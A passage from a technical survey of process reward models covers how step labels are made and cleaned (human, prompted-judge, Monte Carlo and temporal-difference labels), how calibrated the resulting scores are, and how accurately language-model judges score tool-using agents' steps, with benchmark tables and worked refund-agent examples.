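| Monte Carlo | 860k | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |

Human labels gave the best average results with less than a third of the data, and they also worked well on olympiad problems, although PRM800K contains only MATH problems. The Monte Carlo labels did best on grade-school problems and very poorly on hard ones. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on them accepted only 41% of the sound solutions, as one would expect if the completer often fails after correct steps. The PRM trained on the prompted model's labels accepted 97% of the sound solutions but located only 25% of the errors.

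The comparison between the prompted model and the rollouts is cleaner, because both labelled the same 860,000 solutions. The human labels cover different solutions, written by a different model, so some of their advantage may come from the solutions. All of these results come from models of early 2025. The prompted labeller scored 61.2 on ProcessBench, and *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* has since reported 85.2 for a judge with 4 billion parameters. A present-day model might well produce better labels than PRM800K's human annotators did. Better models are less likely to fix the weakness of the Monte Carlo labels, since a stronger completer more often reaches the right answer despite a bad step.

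### Why selection reversed the ranking

In best-of-8 selection, the three sources rank in exactly the opposite order. Their scores differ by at most one percentage point, and all three PRMs did worse than a majority vote among the eight attempts, which reached 66.2%. Still, the reversal has a good explanation.

Selection tests score a PRM on whether it picks solutions with right answers, but many of those solutions contain faulty steps. Zheng and colleagues found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions to GSM8K problems, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Suppose two of eight attempts at an Omni-MATH problem reach the right answer, both through a faulty step. A PRM that judges steps perfectly gives all eight attempts low scores, which provide no good reason to prefer those two. A PRM that misses the faulty steps may well pick one of the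 two, and the test counts that as a success.

Monte Carlo labels produce a more lenient judge than human labels, because they reward any step from which the right answer can still be reached. Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on the ProcessBench solutions that contain wrong steps but reach the right answer. A PRM trained on Wang and colleagues' published labels found the error in 3.8% of these solutions, while one trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%. Several public PRMs also gave their lowest score to the final step, which contains the answer, in more than 40% of attempts, so they work much like ORMs when selecting among attempts.

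Zhang and colleagues multiplied the step scores, which favors correctness scores over forecasts of success. The Monte Carlo PRM, which forecasts success, still came first, so the way they combined the scores doesn't explain the result either.

The same thing could happen with the refund agent, where the database check doesn't detect a skipped confirmation. A PRM that penalises the omission would sometimes reject attempts that pass the check, so a developer who compared PRMs by best-of-8 success would conclude that it was the worse judge.

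### Cleaning up the labels

Monte Carlo rollouts and prompted judges tend to fail for different reasons, so a label is more likely to be correct when they agree. Zhang and colleagues' consensus filter keeps a solution only if both methods place the first error at the same step or both find no error. The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on these did far better on ProcessBench than one trained on the full set with rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on the full set with the prompted judge's labels.

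A toy calculation shows why such a filter works. Suppose each source independently mislabels 40% of the solutions, and its wrong labels are spread evenly over four steps. Both are right 36% of the time, and they agree on a wrong step 4% of the time. The filter then keeps 40% of the data, and 90% of what it keeps is labeled correctly, compared with 60% for either source alone. Real errors aren't independent, though. Both sources can miss the same subtle mistake on an olympiad problem, and the filter can't catch errors they share.

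Zhang and colleagues applied the filter to a larger pool. The resulting 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.2 for the much larger model that had helped label its data. It also beat the majority vote in best-of-8 selection by 1.4 points. Hard labels worked clearly better than soft ones after filtering, though there had been little difference before. Requiring more than one success in eight for a positive label made the PRM worse on both tests. This makes sense if the aim is to judge correctness, because a single success is fair evidence that the prefix is sound, while several failures may only mean that the completer is weak.

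SCAN needs no outside judge. Ding and colleagues keep problems that the completer usually solves from scratch, accept its right-answer solutions to them as fully correct, and spend rollouts only on the wrong-answer ones. They also adjust the soft labels for the completer's ability. If $c_t$ is the share of successful rollouts after step $t$ and $SC$ the completer's self-confidence on the problem, then steps up to two places before the apparent error get the label

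$$\hat y_t = \min\left(\frac{c_t}{SC},\,1\right)$$

Suppose the completer solves a problem 80% of the time. A step followed by seven successes in eight rollouts gets a label of 1, because the problem is no harder than before. A step followed by three successes in eight gets 0.47. Rollouts often place the error slightly too late, so the last few steps before that point are in doubt. Steps further back keep their hard labels.

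On ProcessBench, this procedure cut the share of noisy samples from 56.2% to 19.1% with one completer and from 51.8% to 29.4% with another. A PRM trained on 101,000 samples from a completer with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 56.8, and one trained on 197,000 samples from three completers scored 59.1. SCAN reports a gain of 39.2 points, but this is measured against the base model, which scored 19.9 when prompted as a judge with no PRM training. The better comparison is with a PRM trained on the human-labeled PRM800K, which scored 56.5. SCAN's lead over it comes from the easier problems. On OlympiadBench, SCAN scored 45.9 against 50.7 for PRM800K, and it wrongly flagged errors in more than half of the correct solutions. SCAN also labels as correct every faulty step in the right-answer solutions that it accepts without checking.

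*Noise-aware Learning* addresses those rescued steps by prompting a model to check, for each successful rollout, whether a later step explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If one does, the rollout counts as a failure for the labelled step. With a 7-billion-parameter model as both completer and checker, this raised agreement with the human labels from 61% to 68% of steps. To correct bad labels on good steps, the method then trains a PRM, replaces any label that differs from the PRM's score by more than a threshold, and trains again, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

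The average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with raw Monte Carlo labels to 44.3 after the first correction and 57.4 after the second. One solution in the paper has a step that treats 481 as a prime number, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on raw labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100, and the final one gave it 35.8. The relabelling assumes that little noise remains after the first correction, which is hard to reconcile with labels that still differ from human labels on about three steps in ten. Relabelling evidently helped in this case, but replacing labels with a PRM's own predictions can also entrench its consistent errors.

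### Labels from the PRM's own estimates

Running eight rollouts from every step takes a lot of computation, most of it spent on runs used only to label a single step. Temporal-difference learning, an older idea from reinforcement learning, labels steps using only complete runs. Xi and colleagues use it to train AgentPRM. The agent attempts each task 16 times, and each step gets a label that combines the run's final result with the PRM's current estimates for the steps in between.

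Let $v_t$ be the PRM's current estimate of the chance of success after step $t$. The temporal difference is the change between neighbouring estimates, $\delta_t = v_t - v_{t-1}$, with the actual result $R$ (1 or 0) in place of the last estimate. The label adds the present and later differences to the previous estimate, and shrinks each by another factor of $\lambda$ the further ahead it lies:

$$\hat q_t = v_{t-1} + \sum_{k=0}^{T-t}\lambda^k \delta_{t+k} \;=\; (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1}\lambda^k v_{t+k} \;+\; \lambda^{T-t}R$$

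This version leaves out discounting, the practice of making later rewards count for less. Xi and colleagues set $\lambda = 0.95$. Suppose the refund agent has cancelled the item at step 4, the PRM currently estimates its chance of success at 0.6, and the refund at step 5 succeeds. The label for step 4 is 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.98. If the refund had failed, the label would have been 0.03.

A single label of this kind is very noisy because it mostly reflects how one run ended. But training averages over many runs through similar situations. After each batch, the PRM computes new labels from its improved estimates.

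The weight on the real result is $\lambda^{T-t}$, so it is smaller for steps further from the end. For the first step, it is 81% in a 5-step task, 38% in a 20-step task and 4% in a 64-step task. Early labels in long runs therefore come almost entirely from the PRM's own predictions about later steps, and any errors in those predictions carry over into the early labels.

AgentPRM's loss has one term for the chance of success and one for progress:

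$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\,(v_t-\hat q_t)^2 + \beta\,\big[(v_t - v_{t-1}) - (\hat q_t - \hat q_{t-1})\big]^2$$

with $\beta = 1$. The second term penalises errors in the difference between neighbouring scores. Without it, results on agent tasks fell for both selection and search.

Xi and colleagues tested the PRM on a simulated web shop (WebShop), a grid world with doors and keys (BabyAI) and a crafting game (TextCraft). With a 3-billion-parameter agent and a beam search that kept eight branches, the scores were:

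| Scoring model | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORM | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Step model that copies the final result onto every step | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The gain is large in the shop and negligible in the grid world. Each test used about 100 tasks, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

Xi and colleagues also compared their labels with Monte Carlo labels, which took 1.9 times as many tokens in the shop and 2.8 times as many in the grid world. The Monte Carlo PRM reached 70.5 in the same shop search and 88.3 in the grid world, both below AgentPRM. These results are weaker evidence against rollouts than they seem, because the Monte Carlo version used hard labels with 16 rollouts, which mark a step as good 97% of the time even if the agent succeeds from there only once in five tries. Soft labels from the same rollouts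 would have kept much more information, but Xi and colleagues don't report testing them.

Tree search offers another way to reuse runs. Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2025), in *MASPRM*, score the messages that several cooperating language models send one another. Their search grows a tree of possible messages, runs each branch it explores to a final answer, and credits the result to every message along the way. The PRM then learns from pairs of alternatives at the same point. If $V^+$ is its score for the message with the better average result and $V^-$ its score for the other, the loss is

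$$-\log\frac{e^{V^+}}{e^{V^+}+e^{V^-}}$$

With 7-billion-parameter scorers, the PRM beat an ORM by 4.1 to 14.5 points on four reasoning benchmarks. Adding the same amount to the scores of all the alternatives at one point does not change the loss, so training never directly determines how messages at different points compare. This is a drawback for beam search, which compares messages at different points when it decides which branches to keep.

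### When the task can't be rewound

In mathematics, the text so far is the entire state of the task, so a completer can continue any partial solution as many times as the developer likes. An agent's state also includes the database, the open web page, the files on disk and whatever the customer currently believes. To run eight continuations from step 4 of the refund task, the developer must restore all of that state eight times. The developer can do this in a simulated shop if its designers built in a way to save and reload the state. Otherwise, the developer can replay the first four actions, but the replay reaches the same point only if the customer gives the same answers.

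The next obstacle is the amount of compute that rollouts require. Ding and colleagues estimate that labeling a ten-step mathematical solution takes 80 rollouts, or eight per step, and these rollouts are short. The software-engineering agents mentioned earlier averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per run. At eight rollouts per turn, labeling one such run would take 512 rollouts. Each would cover half a run on average, for a total of about 34 million tokens.

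Rollouts on a live system would also issue real refunds. Temporal-difference labels need no extra rollouts, because they use only runs that the agent makes anyway. But those runs must include failures for the PRM to learn from, and a real shop would prefer not to have the agent fail while serving customers. All three of Xi and colleagues' test environments are simulations.

Where rollouts are possible, their labels catch some agent errors very well. If the agent cancels the whole order and nobody can reinstate it, all eight continuations fail and the step gets a 0, so no judge needs to know the shop's systems. Rollout labels miss a skipped policy check, as do temporal-difference labels, because both rely on the database check. For such omissions, and for tasks with no outcome check, the labels have to come from people or a prompted model, though there have been recent attempts to train PRMs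 without any labels.

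## When a step score can be read as a probability

A PRM trained on rollout results outputs a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance that the task will succeed if about 80% of the prefixes with that score lead to success. A developer can test this by collecting many prefixes that the PRM scored near 0.8, letting the agent finish each one, and counting the successes. Researchers who have done this have usually found fewer successes than the scores implied.

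### Calibration and discrimination

Let $Y$ be 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. A judge's score $r$ is calibrated if

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid r=p) = p$$

for every value $p$ that the judge outputs. The same definition works for correctness scores, with $c_t$ in place of $Y$. Discrimination is how well the scores separate successes from failures, whatever their scale. A common measure of it is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

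Suppose ten refund attempts have reached step 3, and four of them will succeed. Judge A scores those four at 0.9 and the six failures at 0.6. It ranks the attempts perfectly but is overconfident, since its average score is 0.72 and only 40% succeed. Judge B scores all ten at 0.4, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing between attempts.

Three measures of calibration come up repeatedly in this literature. For $n$ scores $r_i$ with outcomes $y_i$, the Brier score is the mean squared error:

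$$\text{Brier} = \frac1n\sum_i (r_i-y_i)^2$$

The positive Brier score counts only overestimates:

$$\text{Positive Brier} = \frac1n\sum_i \max(r_i-y_i,\,0)^2$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the scores into bins, takes the gap between the average score and the share of successes in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number $n_b$ of scores in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{mean score}_b - \text{share of successes}_b\big|$$

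For Judge A, each success adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the squared error and each failure adds 0.6² = 0.36. The total is 2.20, so the Brier score is 0.22. The failures account for 0.216 of that score. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40.

| | AUROC | Brier | Positive Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A (0.9 or 0.6) | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.216 | 0.40 |
| Judge B (always 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.096 | 0 |

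The useless judge has a much better ECE, while the useful one has a slightly better Brier score. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, explain the difference with a decomposition from 1973. The Brier score equals a calibration error, minus a term for how well the scores separate easy cases from hard ones, plus a constant set by the overall success rate. For Judge A this is 0.22 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.22, and for Judge B it is 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. ECE measures only calibration, and its value also depends on how the scores are binned. If all ten of Judge A's scores fell into one wide bin, its ECE would drop from 0.40 to 0.32.

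Judge A is also much easier to correct. Replacing its scores of 0.9 with 1 and 0.6 with 0 makes it perfect on these ten attempts, but Judge B would remain uninformative whatever value replaced its 0.4.

### Why PRMs overestimate

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, had six language models write solutions to two sets of competition problems, MATH500 and the harder AIME exams of 2024 and 2025. They ran rollouts from each prefix and compared the PRM's score with the share of rollouts that succeeded. The scores were mostly too high. For the strongest PRM they tested, the ECE on MATH500 was 0.10 when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the solutions and 0.28 when a 1-billion-parameter Llama model did. On AIME, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.51 across the six models.

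Part of this gap arises because Zhang and colleagues trained that PRM to judge whether steps are correct, so it may rightly give a high score to steps on a hard AIME problem even when they are unlikely to lead to the correct answer. Park and colleagues also tested the Math-Shepherd PRM, whose hard labels are positive 83% of the time for a step with only a 20% chance of success.

The remaining cause applies even to a PRM with ideal soft labels. The chance of success depends on which model finishes the task, and a standard PRM gets no information about that model. *$V_0$* (2026) points out that such a PRM can't distinguish a problem that is hard for a weak model from one that is hard for a strong model.

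Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the two kinds of error. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy that produced the rollout labels and $\pi_2$ the policy whose steps the PRM now scores. Then

$$r - q^{\pi_2} = \underbrace{(r - q^{\pi_1})}_{\text{model error}} + \underbrace{(q^{\pi_1} - q^{\pi_2})}_{\text{policy mismatch}}$$

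Take again the half-finished refund that a strong agent completes 90% of the time and a weak agent 20% of the time. A PRM trained on the strong agent's rollouts scores it 0.85. For the weak agent, this is 0.65 too high:

$$0.85 - 0.20 = (0.85 - 0.90) + (0.90 - 0.20) = -0.05 + 0.70$$

The PRM's forecast is accurate for the strong agent, which labelled its data, and is too low by only 0.05. More rollouts from that agent would at best remove this error, which would raise the forecast and make it worse for the weak agent. When the weak agent labels the data and the strong agent is scored, the mismatch is −0.70 and the PRM underestimates. Policy mismatch therefore causes overestimation only when the labelling policy is the stronger one.

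Qiao and colleagues looked for both terms, the PRM's own error and the mismatch, in a PRM for problems that involve images. When the labels came from the same source as its training data, the PRM's errors scattered around zero on a familiar type of problem and were larger on geometry problems withheld from training. When a 2-billion-parameter model did the rollouts instead, the errors shifted upward on the familiar type of problem and shifted more on an unfamiliar benchmark. Both terms contribute to the errors on that benchmark, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

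### Predicting a range instead of a point

The direct remedy for policy mismatch is to run the new policy and correct the scores. Park and colleagues took 500 problems from the MATH training set, had the target model write solutions, and estimated the chance of success at each prefix from further rollouts. They then replaced the PRM's last layer with one that predicts several quantiles of that chance, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. If $\tilde p$ is the observed success rate and $r^{(\beta)}$ the predicted $\beta$-quantile, the loss for that quantile is

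$$\beta\,\max(0,\;\tilde p - r^{(\beta)}) + (1-\beta)\,\max(0,\;r^{(\beta)}-\tilde p)$$

For the 10th percentile, an overestimate of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.18, while an underestimate of the same size gives a loss of 0.02. The average loss is lowest when the observed rate exceeds the estimate about 90% of the time.

Older calibration methods rescale every score by the same rule, so they can't lower one score of 0.8 without lowering every other 0.8. The new calibration layer takes the PRM's internal representation of the prefix as input, which lets it correct scores more on hard problems than on easy ones. In Park and colleagues' tests, it reduced calibration error more than any of three older methods did.

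| Model writing the solutions | MATH500 ECE, before → after | AIME ECE, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.279 → 0.094 | 0.236 → 0.004 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.098 → 0.086 | 0.355 → 0.098 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 7 billion | 0.110 → 0.086 | 0.508 → 0.069 |

The AIME results are weaker evidence of good calibration than they appear. The small Llama model solves only 0.4% of AIME problems per attempt, so a judge that always predicted failure would also have an expected calibration error near zero. The improvement for the distilled model is more convincing because that model succeeds 14% of the time.

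Quantile regression fits each percentile separately, so its estimate of the 80th percentile can be higher than its estimate of the 90th. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, prevent this with optimal transport, which here means learning an increasing function that maps the PRM's scores to the distribution of observed success rates. They can then read off any percentile without retraining. Across the same six models, their method cut ECE by an average of 70% on MATH500 and 52% on AIME, compared with 47% and 25% for their version of quantile regression.

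On AIME, however, most of Ma and colleagues' calibrated errors are still between 0.30 and 0.42, far above the figures in Park and colleagues' paper. Even before calibration, the PRM's ECE for the distilled Qwen model is 0.51 in one paper and 0.77 in the other. The two groups evidently measured different things, so only comparisons within each paper are safe. Ma and colleagues also report that their method can't fix a PRM that ranks badly, as Judge B does.

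### BetaPRM: a score and its reliability

A standard PRM gives the same 0.7 to a prefix it can assess well and to one it can barely assess. BetaPRM, from Li and colleagues, outputs a mean $\mu$, which serves as the usual score, and a concentration $\kappa$, which measures how precise the score is. Together they define a Beta distribution, a standard distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, with parameters $\alpha = \mu\kappa$ and $\beta = (1-\mu)\kappa$. Its standard deviation is

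$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

With $\mu = 0.7$, a concentration of 4 gives a standard deviation of 0.20, and a concentration of 50 gives 0.06.

The training data are counts: $K$ successes in $N$ rollouts. BetaPRM is trained to make the observed count likely under the Beta-Binomial distribution, which averages the ordinary binomial probability of $K$ over all the success rates that the Beta distribution allows:

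$$\Pr(K \mid N) = \binom{N}{K}\frac{B(K+\alpha,\;N-K+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where $B$ is the Beta function. Suppose BetaPRM gives a refund prefix a mean of 0.75, and the developer runs four rollouts.

| | Probability of 3 successes | Probability of 1 success |
|---|---|---|
| $\kappa = 40$ | 40% | 5% |
| $\kappa = 4$ | 29% | 9% |

A high concentration $\kappa$ lowers the loss when the count matches the mean $\mu$ and raises it when it doesn't. If counts vary widely among prefixes that the model treats as similar, the loss is lowest at a low $\kappa$. An extra term in the loss penalises high concentration in proportion to the gap between $\mu$ and $K/N$. Removing that term lowered accuracy in best-of-16 selection by about one point.

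Li and colleagues trained BetaPRM on visual reasoning data with 16 rollouts per prefix. In best-of-16 selection, it beat a standard PRM by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average, depending on the base model, but it detected wrong steps about as well. The selection rule also penalized steps with high uncertainty, so the gain comes from the reliability estimate as well as from better mean scores.

They also used the uncertainty to decide when to stop sampling. The system generates solutions in batches and stops once the best solution's lower bound exceeds every other solution's upper bound. Otherwise, it picks an uncertain step in another promising solution and samples new continuations from just before it. This used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than generating all 16 solutions, and accuracy rose on all four benchmarks. When they ran the same procedure with a standard PRM and treated scores near 0.5 as uncertain,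 accuracy was lower on every benchmark.

None of this makes the mean accurate. Qiao and colleagues tested BetaPRM against rollouts on four visual benchmarks and found an average ECE of 0.286, worse than the 0.257 of a standard PRM. They were promoting a rival method, but the result is plausible. Concentration reflects how much the labelling policy's counts vary, so a prefix that a strong labelling policy reliably completes gets a high mean and high concentration, even if the agent now in use will probably fail.

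### BayesianPRM: lowering the scores under disagreement

Qiao and colleagues' method, BayesianPRM, puts several scoring heads on one shared language model. Each head has its own fixed random component, which keeps the heads from all giving the same score. The final score is a weighted average of the heads' scores, and the method sets the weights in two stages.

Suppose three heads score a refund prefix 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. With equal weights, the average is 0.67. In the first stage, each head's weight is proportional to the probability it assigned to the observed rollouts. If five of eight rollouts succeeded, a head with score $r$ gets a weight proportional to $r^5(1-r)^3$. The weights are then 0.08, 0.62 and 0.30, and the average is 0.63. New prefixes have no rollouts, so a small network learns from held-out data to predict the weights.

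The second stage multiplies each weight by $e^{-r/\beta_2}$, which shifts weight toward the lower scores, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The constant $\beta_2$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\beta_2 = 0.5$, the weights become 0.04, 0.51 and 0.45, and the final score is 0.57.

On the four visual benchmarks, BayesianPRM lowered the average ECE from 0.257 to 0.186 and the positive Brier score from 0.195 to 0.148. In best-of-16 selection, it reached 56.5%, compared with 55.0% for the standard PRM and 54.3% for a majority vote. Removing either stage worsened both calibration and selection.

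The second stage, which Qiao and colleagues present as the answer to policy mismatch, contains no information about the new policy. A weighted average can't fall below the lowest head, so if a strong agent's rollouts have trained every head to score the half-finished refund at 0.9, the score stays at 0.9 whichever agent takes over. If the new agent is stronger than the one that produced the labels, the correction moves the score in the wrong direction. Quantile regression needs fresh rollouts from the new policy, but those rollouts measure the mismatch.

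### Calibration with a hundred labels

Correctness scores don't depend on who continues, so they avoid policy mismatch and are much cheaper to calibrate. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, use a 27-billion-parameter language model with an added layer that answers a multiple-choice question with a probability for each option. They ask each question with the options in both orders and average the results, because judges tend to favour options by position. They then adjust the probability $p$ with two fitted numbers, $a$ and $b$:

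$$r = \sigma\!\left(a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, for example, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.77.

On the 16,548 labelled steps of ProcessBench, fitting the adjustment on 100 labelled solutions cut the step-level ECE from 0.073 to 0.011. Other judges did nearly as well with the same labels:

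| Judge, after calibration on 100 labelled solutions | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same language model, ordinary prompted judge | 0.015 | 0.058 | 0.940 |
| Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter PRM | 0.012 | 0.051 | 0.954 |
| Decision model | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.972 |

The prompted judge started at 0.211, so its calibration improved more than the decision model's. After calibration, the three judges have nearly the same ECE, and the decision model's advantage is in the other two columns. Agnihotri and Kapoor make this point and base their comparisons on the Brier score.

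Calibration that fits only two numbers isn't always accurate on a different task. After the two numbers were fitted on whole answers to a mixed set of mathematics problems, the judge gave an average probability of 0.28 on problems that a small model mostly fails, where only 17% of the answers were right. On code, answers that the judge scored above 0.9 before any adjustment were right only 74% of the time, compared with 94% on a general-knowledge test. The paper suggests that a judge that reads code without running it can't see the unusual input on which the code fails. A judge of the refund agent has the same difficulty if it reads the transcript but can't query the database.

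Nearly all the evidence on calibrating PRMs comes from mathematics or visual reasoning, where rollouts take little compute and each one can be checked against a known answer. Park and colleagues name agents as a direction for future work.

### Does ranking need calibration?

Best-of-N selection, beam search and preference pairs use only the order of the scores, so calibrating the scores with an increasing function doesn't help them. Judge A picks the same refund attempt whether its scores are 0.9 and 0.6 or 1 and 0. Park and colleagues agree, and in their selection experiments they ranked solutions with the original, uncalibrated PRM.

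The objection holds when each option has a single score, but it can fail when a developer combines several step scores before ranking. Suppose one attempt has step scores of 0.50 and 0.88 and another has 0.70 and 0.70. The second has the higher mean, 0.70 against 0.69. Squaring every score keeps the individual scores in the same order, but the means become 0.51 for the first attempt and 0.49 for the second, so the first now ranks higher.

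Multiplying step scores can give the wrong probability that all steps succeed, even when each score is calibrated. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps that each succeed half the time, so a constant score of 0.5 is calibrated for both, and the product is 0.25. If both steps succeed whenever the same coin lands heads, the true probability that both succeed is 0.5. If one needs heads and the other tails, it is 0. The product is right only if each score is the probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did.

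They measured this effect in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores. They counted a step as correct if it did not increase the distance to the goal. After 20 steps, the product of the average step success rates was 0.49, but 62% of runs had no wrong steps, because errors tend to occur in the same runs. In a separate test on chains of four questions, they multiplied the model's stated confidence in each answer to get a confidence for the whole chain. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains, mainly because multiplying compounded the overconfidence in each answer.

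Deciding how many attempts to make also requires real probabilities. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, reaching a chance $C$ of at least one success takes

$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

attempts, rounded up. With $C = 0.99$ and a score of 0.9, two attempts are enough. If the true probability is 0.2, the developer needs 21, and two attempts give only a 36% chance.

Park and colleagues tested this rule on MATH500, using the PRM's score for the problem before the first step. With the uncalibrated PRM, the rule stopped after about one attempt for all six models, because the PRM had no information about which model was solving the problem. The small Llama model then solved 23% of the problems, the same as with a single attempt, compared with 48% for best-of-64. With calibrated scores, it solved 46% using 64% of the full budget. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, also with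 calibrated scores, solved 84% using 23% of the budget, compared with 85% for best-of-64.

Thresholds have the same weakness. A shop might let the agent issue a refund only if its chance of success is at least 0.8, and otherwise call a person. If the PRM gives a score of 0.85 when the true chance is 0.2, the agent will issue the refund without calling anyone. Even a calibrated score doesn't determine where the threshold should be. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong person. Both mistakes may be equally likely, so the decision to intervene should depend on how much intervening would improve the expected result.

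Comparing scores across tasks also requires calibration. If a reviewer has time to check only the ten least promising of 100 refund cases, a PRM that overestimates most on hard cases will leave those cases out of the ten, even if it ranks the steps within each case perfectly. Applying a single increasing function to all the scores can't fix this, because the error differs from case to case.

### Errors that an average hides

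A judge can be calibrated over all steps and still be badly wrong about one kind of action. Suppose it gives a score of 0.8 to each of 80 order lookups and 20 refunds. The task succeeds after 72 of the lookups and 8 of the refunds, so 80 of the 100 steps are followed by success and the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. But the success rate is 90% after lookups and 40% after refunds, so the score is twice the true rate for refunds, which can't be undone.

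Evidence that real errors vary in this way comes mostly from studies of agents' confidence in their own work, not from PRMs. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search made agents more overconfident, while running code made them less so. It attributes the difference to feedback, which is noisy from search but not from running code.

Errors also vary with the step's position in the run. Lin and colleagues asked agents to estimate after every step their chance of completing the task. On HotpotQA, a 32-billion-parameter model's forecasts were 10 points too low early in a run and 29 points too high late in it. The pooled ECE of 0.125 did not show this pattern. Fitting one correction to all the forecasts reduced the pooled ECE to 0.028 but left the late errors almost unchanged.

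In ALFWorld, where runs lasted up to 50 steps, a 9-billion-parameter model's forecasts of success went from 12 points too low to 42 points too high. Successful runs tend to finish early, so most runs still going at step 45 are failing, but the agent's forecasts don't fall to match. A baseline that predicted success only from the number of steps taken so far had better calibration and ranking than the agent's forecasts.

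*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains household agents to forecast the final outcome after each step. It takes the success labels from rollouts that GRPO already generates, so it needs no extra rollouts, and the labels come from the same policy that makes the forecasts. This addresses policy mismatch, but each kind of action still needs enough labels to reveal errors in its forecasts. With only 20 refunds, for example, the standard error of a 40% success rate is 11 percentage points, which is small enough to detect an overestimate of 40 points but not one of 10.

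## How accurate step judges are outside mathematics

Judges make many more mistakes on an agent's steps than on steps in a mathematical solution. A mathematical solution contains everything the judge needs, while an agent's steps also depend on tool results, a company's rules and the state of a website or file system.

### Step labels for tool-using agents

For AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues had five language models attempt 200 tasks from HotpotQA, τ²-Bench, GAIA (research questions that need web searches and files) and BFCL (multi-turn tool use). Annotators marked a step as correct if it was accurate and moved the task forward. They marked it as neutral if it was reasonable but had little effect, such as opening a valid link that returned an error, and as wrong if it misread a result, broke a rule or repeated a failed action without changing anything.

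Two annotators labelled every trajectory and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.767. They could see labels from three language models, which might have influenced them, but their final labels matched the models' labels on only 67% to 72% of steps.

Fan and colleagues then tested 20 language models as prompted judges. They measured how often each judge matched the step labels, and how often it found the first wrong step in a trajectory or correctly reported that there was none.

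| Judge | Step labels matched | First error located |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with extended reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, with extended reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters, with extended reasoning | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 54.4% | 42.1% |

The step figures overstate how well the models judge steps. A little over 60% of all steps in the benchmark are correct, so a judge that marked every step correct would beat at least seven of the 20 models on that measure.

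The step figures also depend on the benchmark's rule that a step built on an uncorrected mistake is wrong too. Suppose the refund agent takes ten steps, misreads the policy at step 3 and relies on the misreading from then on. Steps 3 to 10 are then all wrong, so the one misreading counts eight times in the step figure but only once in the first-error figure. A judge that marks steps as wrong only from step 4 onward matches nine of the ten labels but gets the first error wrong. A judge that marks every step as correct matches only two labels.

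Step accuracy therefore mostly measures whether a judge recognises that a run has gone wrong, while first-error accuracy measures whether it finds where. The two can rank judges differently, and first-error accuracy matters more for credit assignment. On BFCL, Gemini 3 Flash without extended reasoning matched 77.6% of step labels but located the first error in only 40.8% of runs. GPT-5.2 Chat matched only 71.6% of labels but located 58.0% of first errors.

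Judges also tend to be too lenient. Fan and colleagues examined Gemini 3 Flash and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, and both marked too many steps as correct. They had the most trouble with neutral steps, probably because the value of a search or a lookup often depends on whether the agent uses the result later.

In one airline trajectory, one judge missed an error and another marked correct steps as wrong. A customer with a delayed flight claims to be a Gold member, and the agent offers a $50 certificate without checking the claim. The agent then looks up the account, finds a regular membership and raises the discrepancy. The annotators marked only the offer as wrong. Gemini 3 Flash marked every step as correct. GPT-5.2 caught the offer but also marked three later steps as wrong, partly because it misread a request for details as a promise of compensation.

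### Choosing among eight attempts

Fan and colleagues also used five of the judges to choose among eight attempts at GAIA tasks. One rule picked the first attempt that the judge labeled successful, and another picked the attempt with the highest share of steps labeled correct. A two-stage rule kept only the attempts labeled successful, then used the step labels to choose among them.

| Judge | Outcome judgement | Share of correct steps | Two-stage |
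|---|---|---|---|
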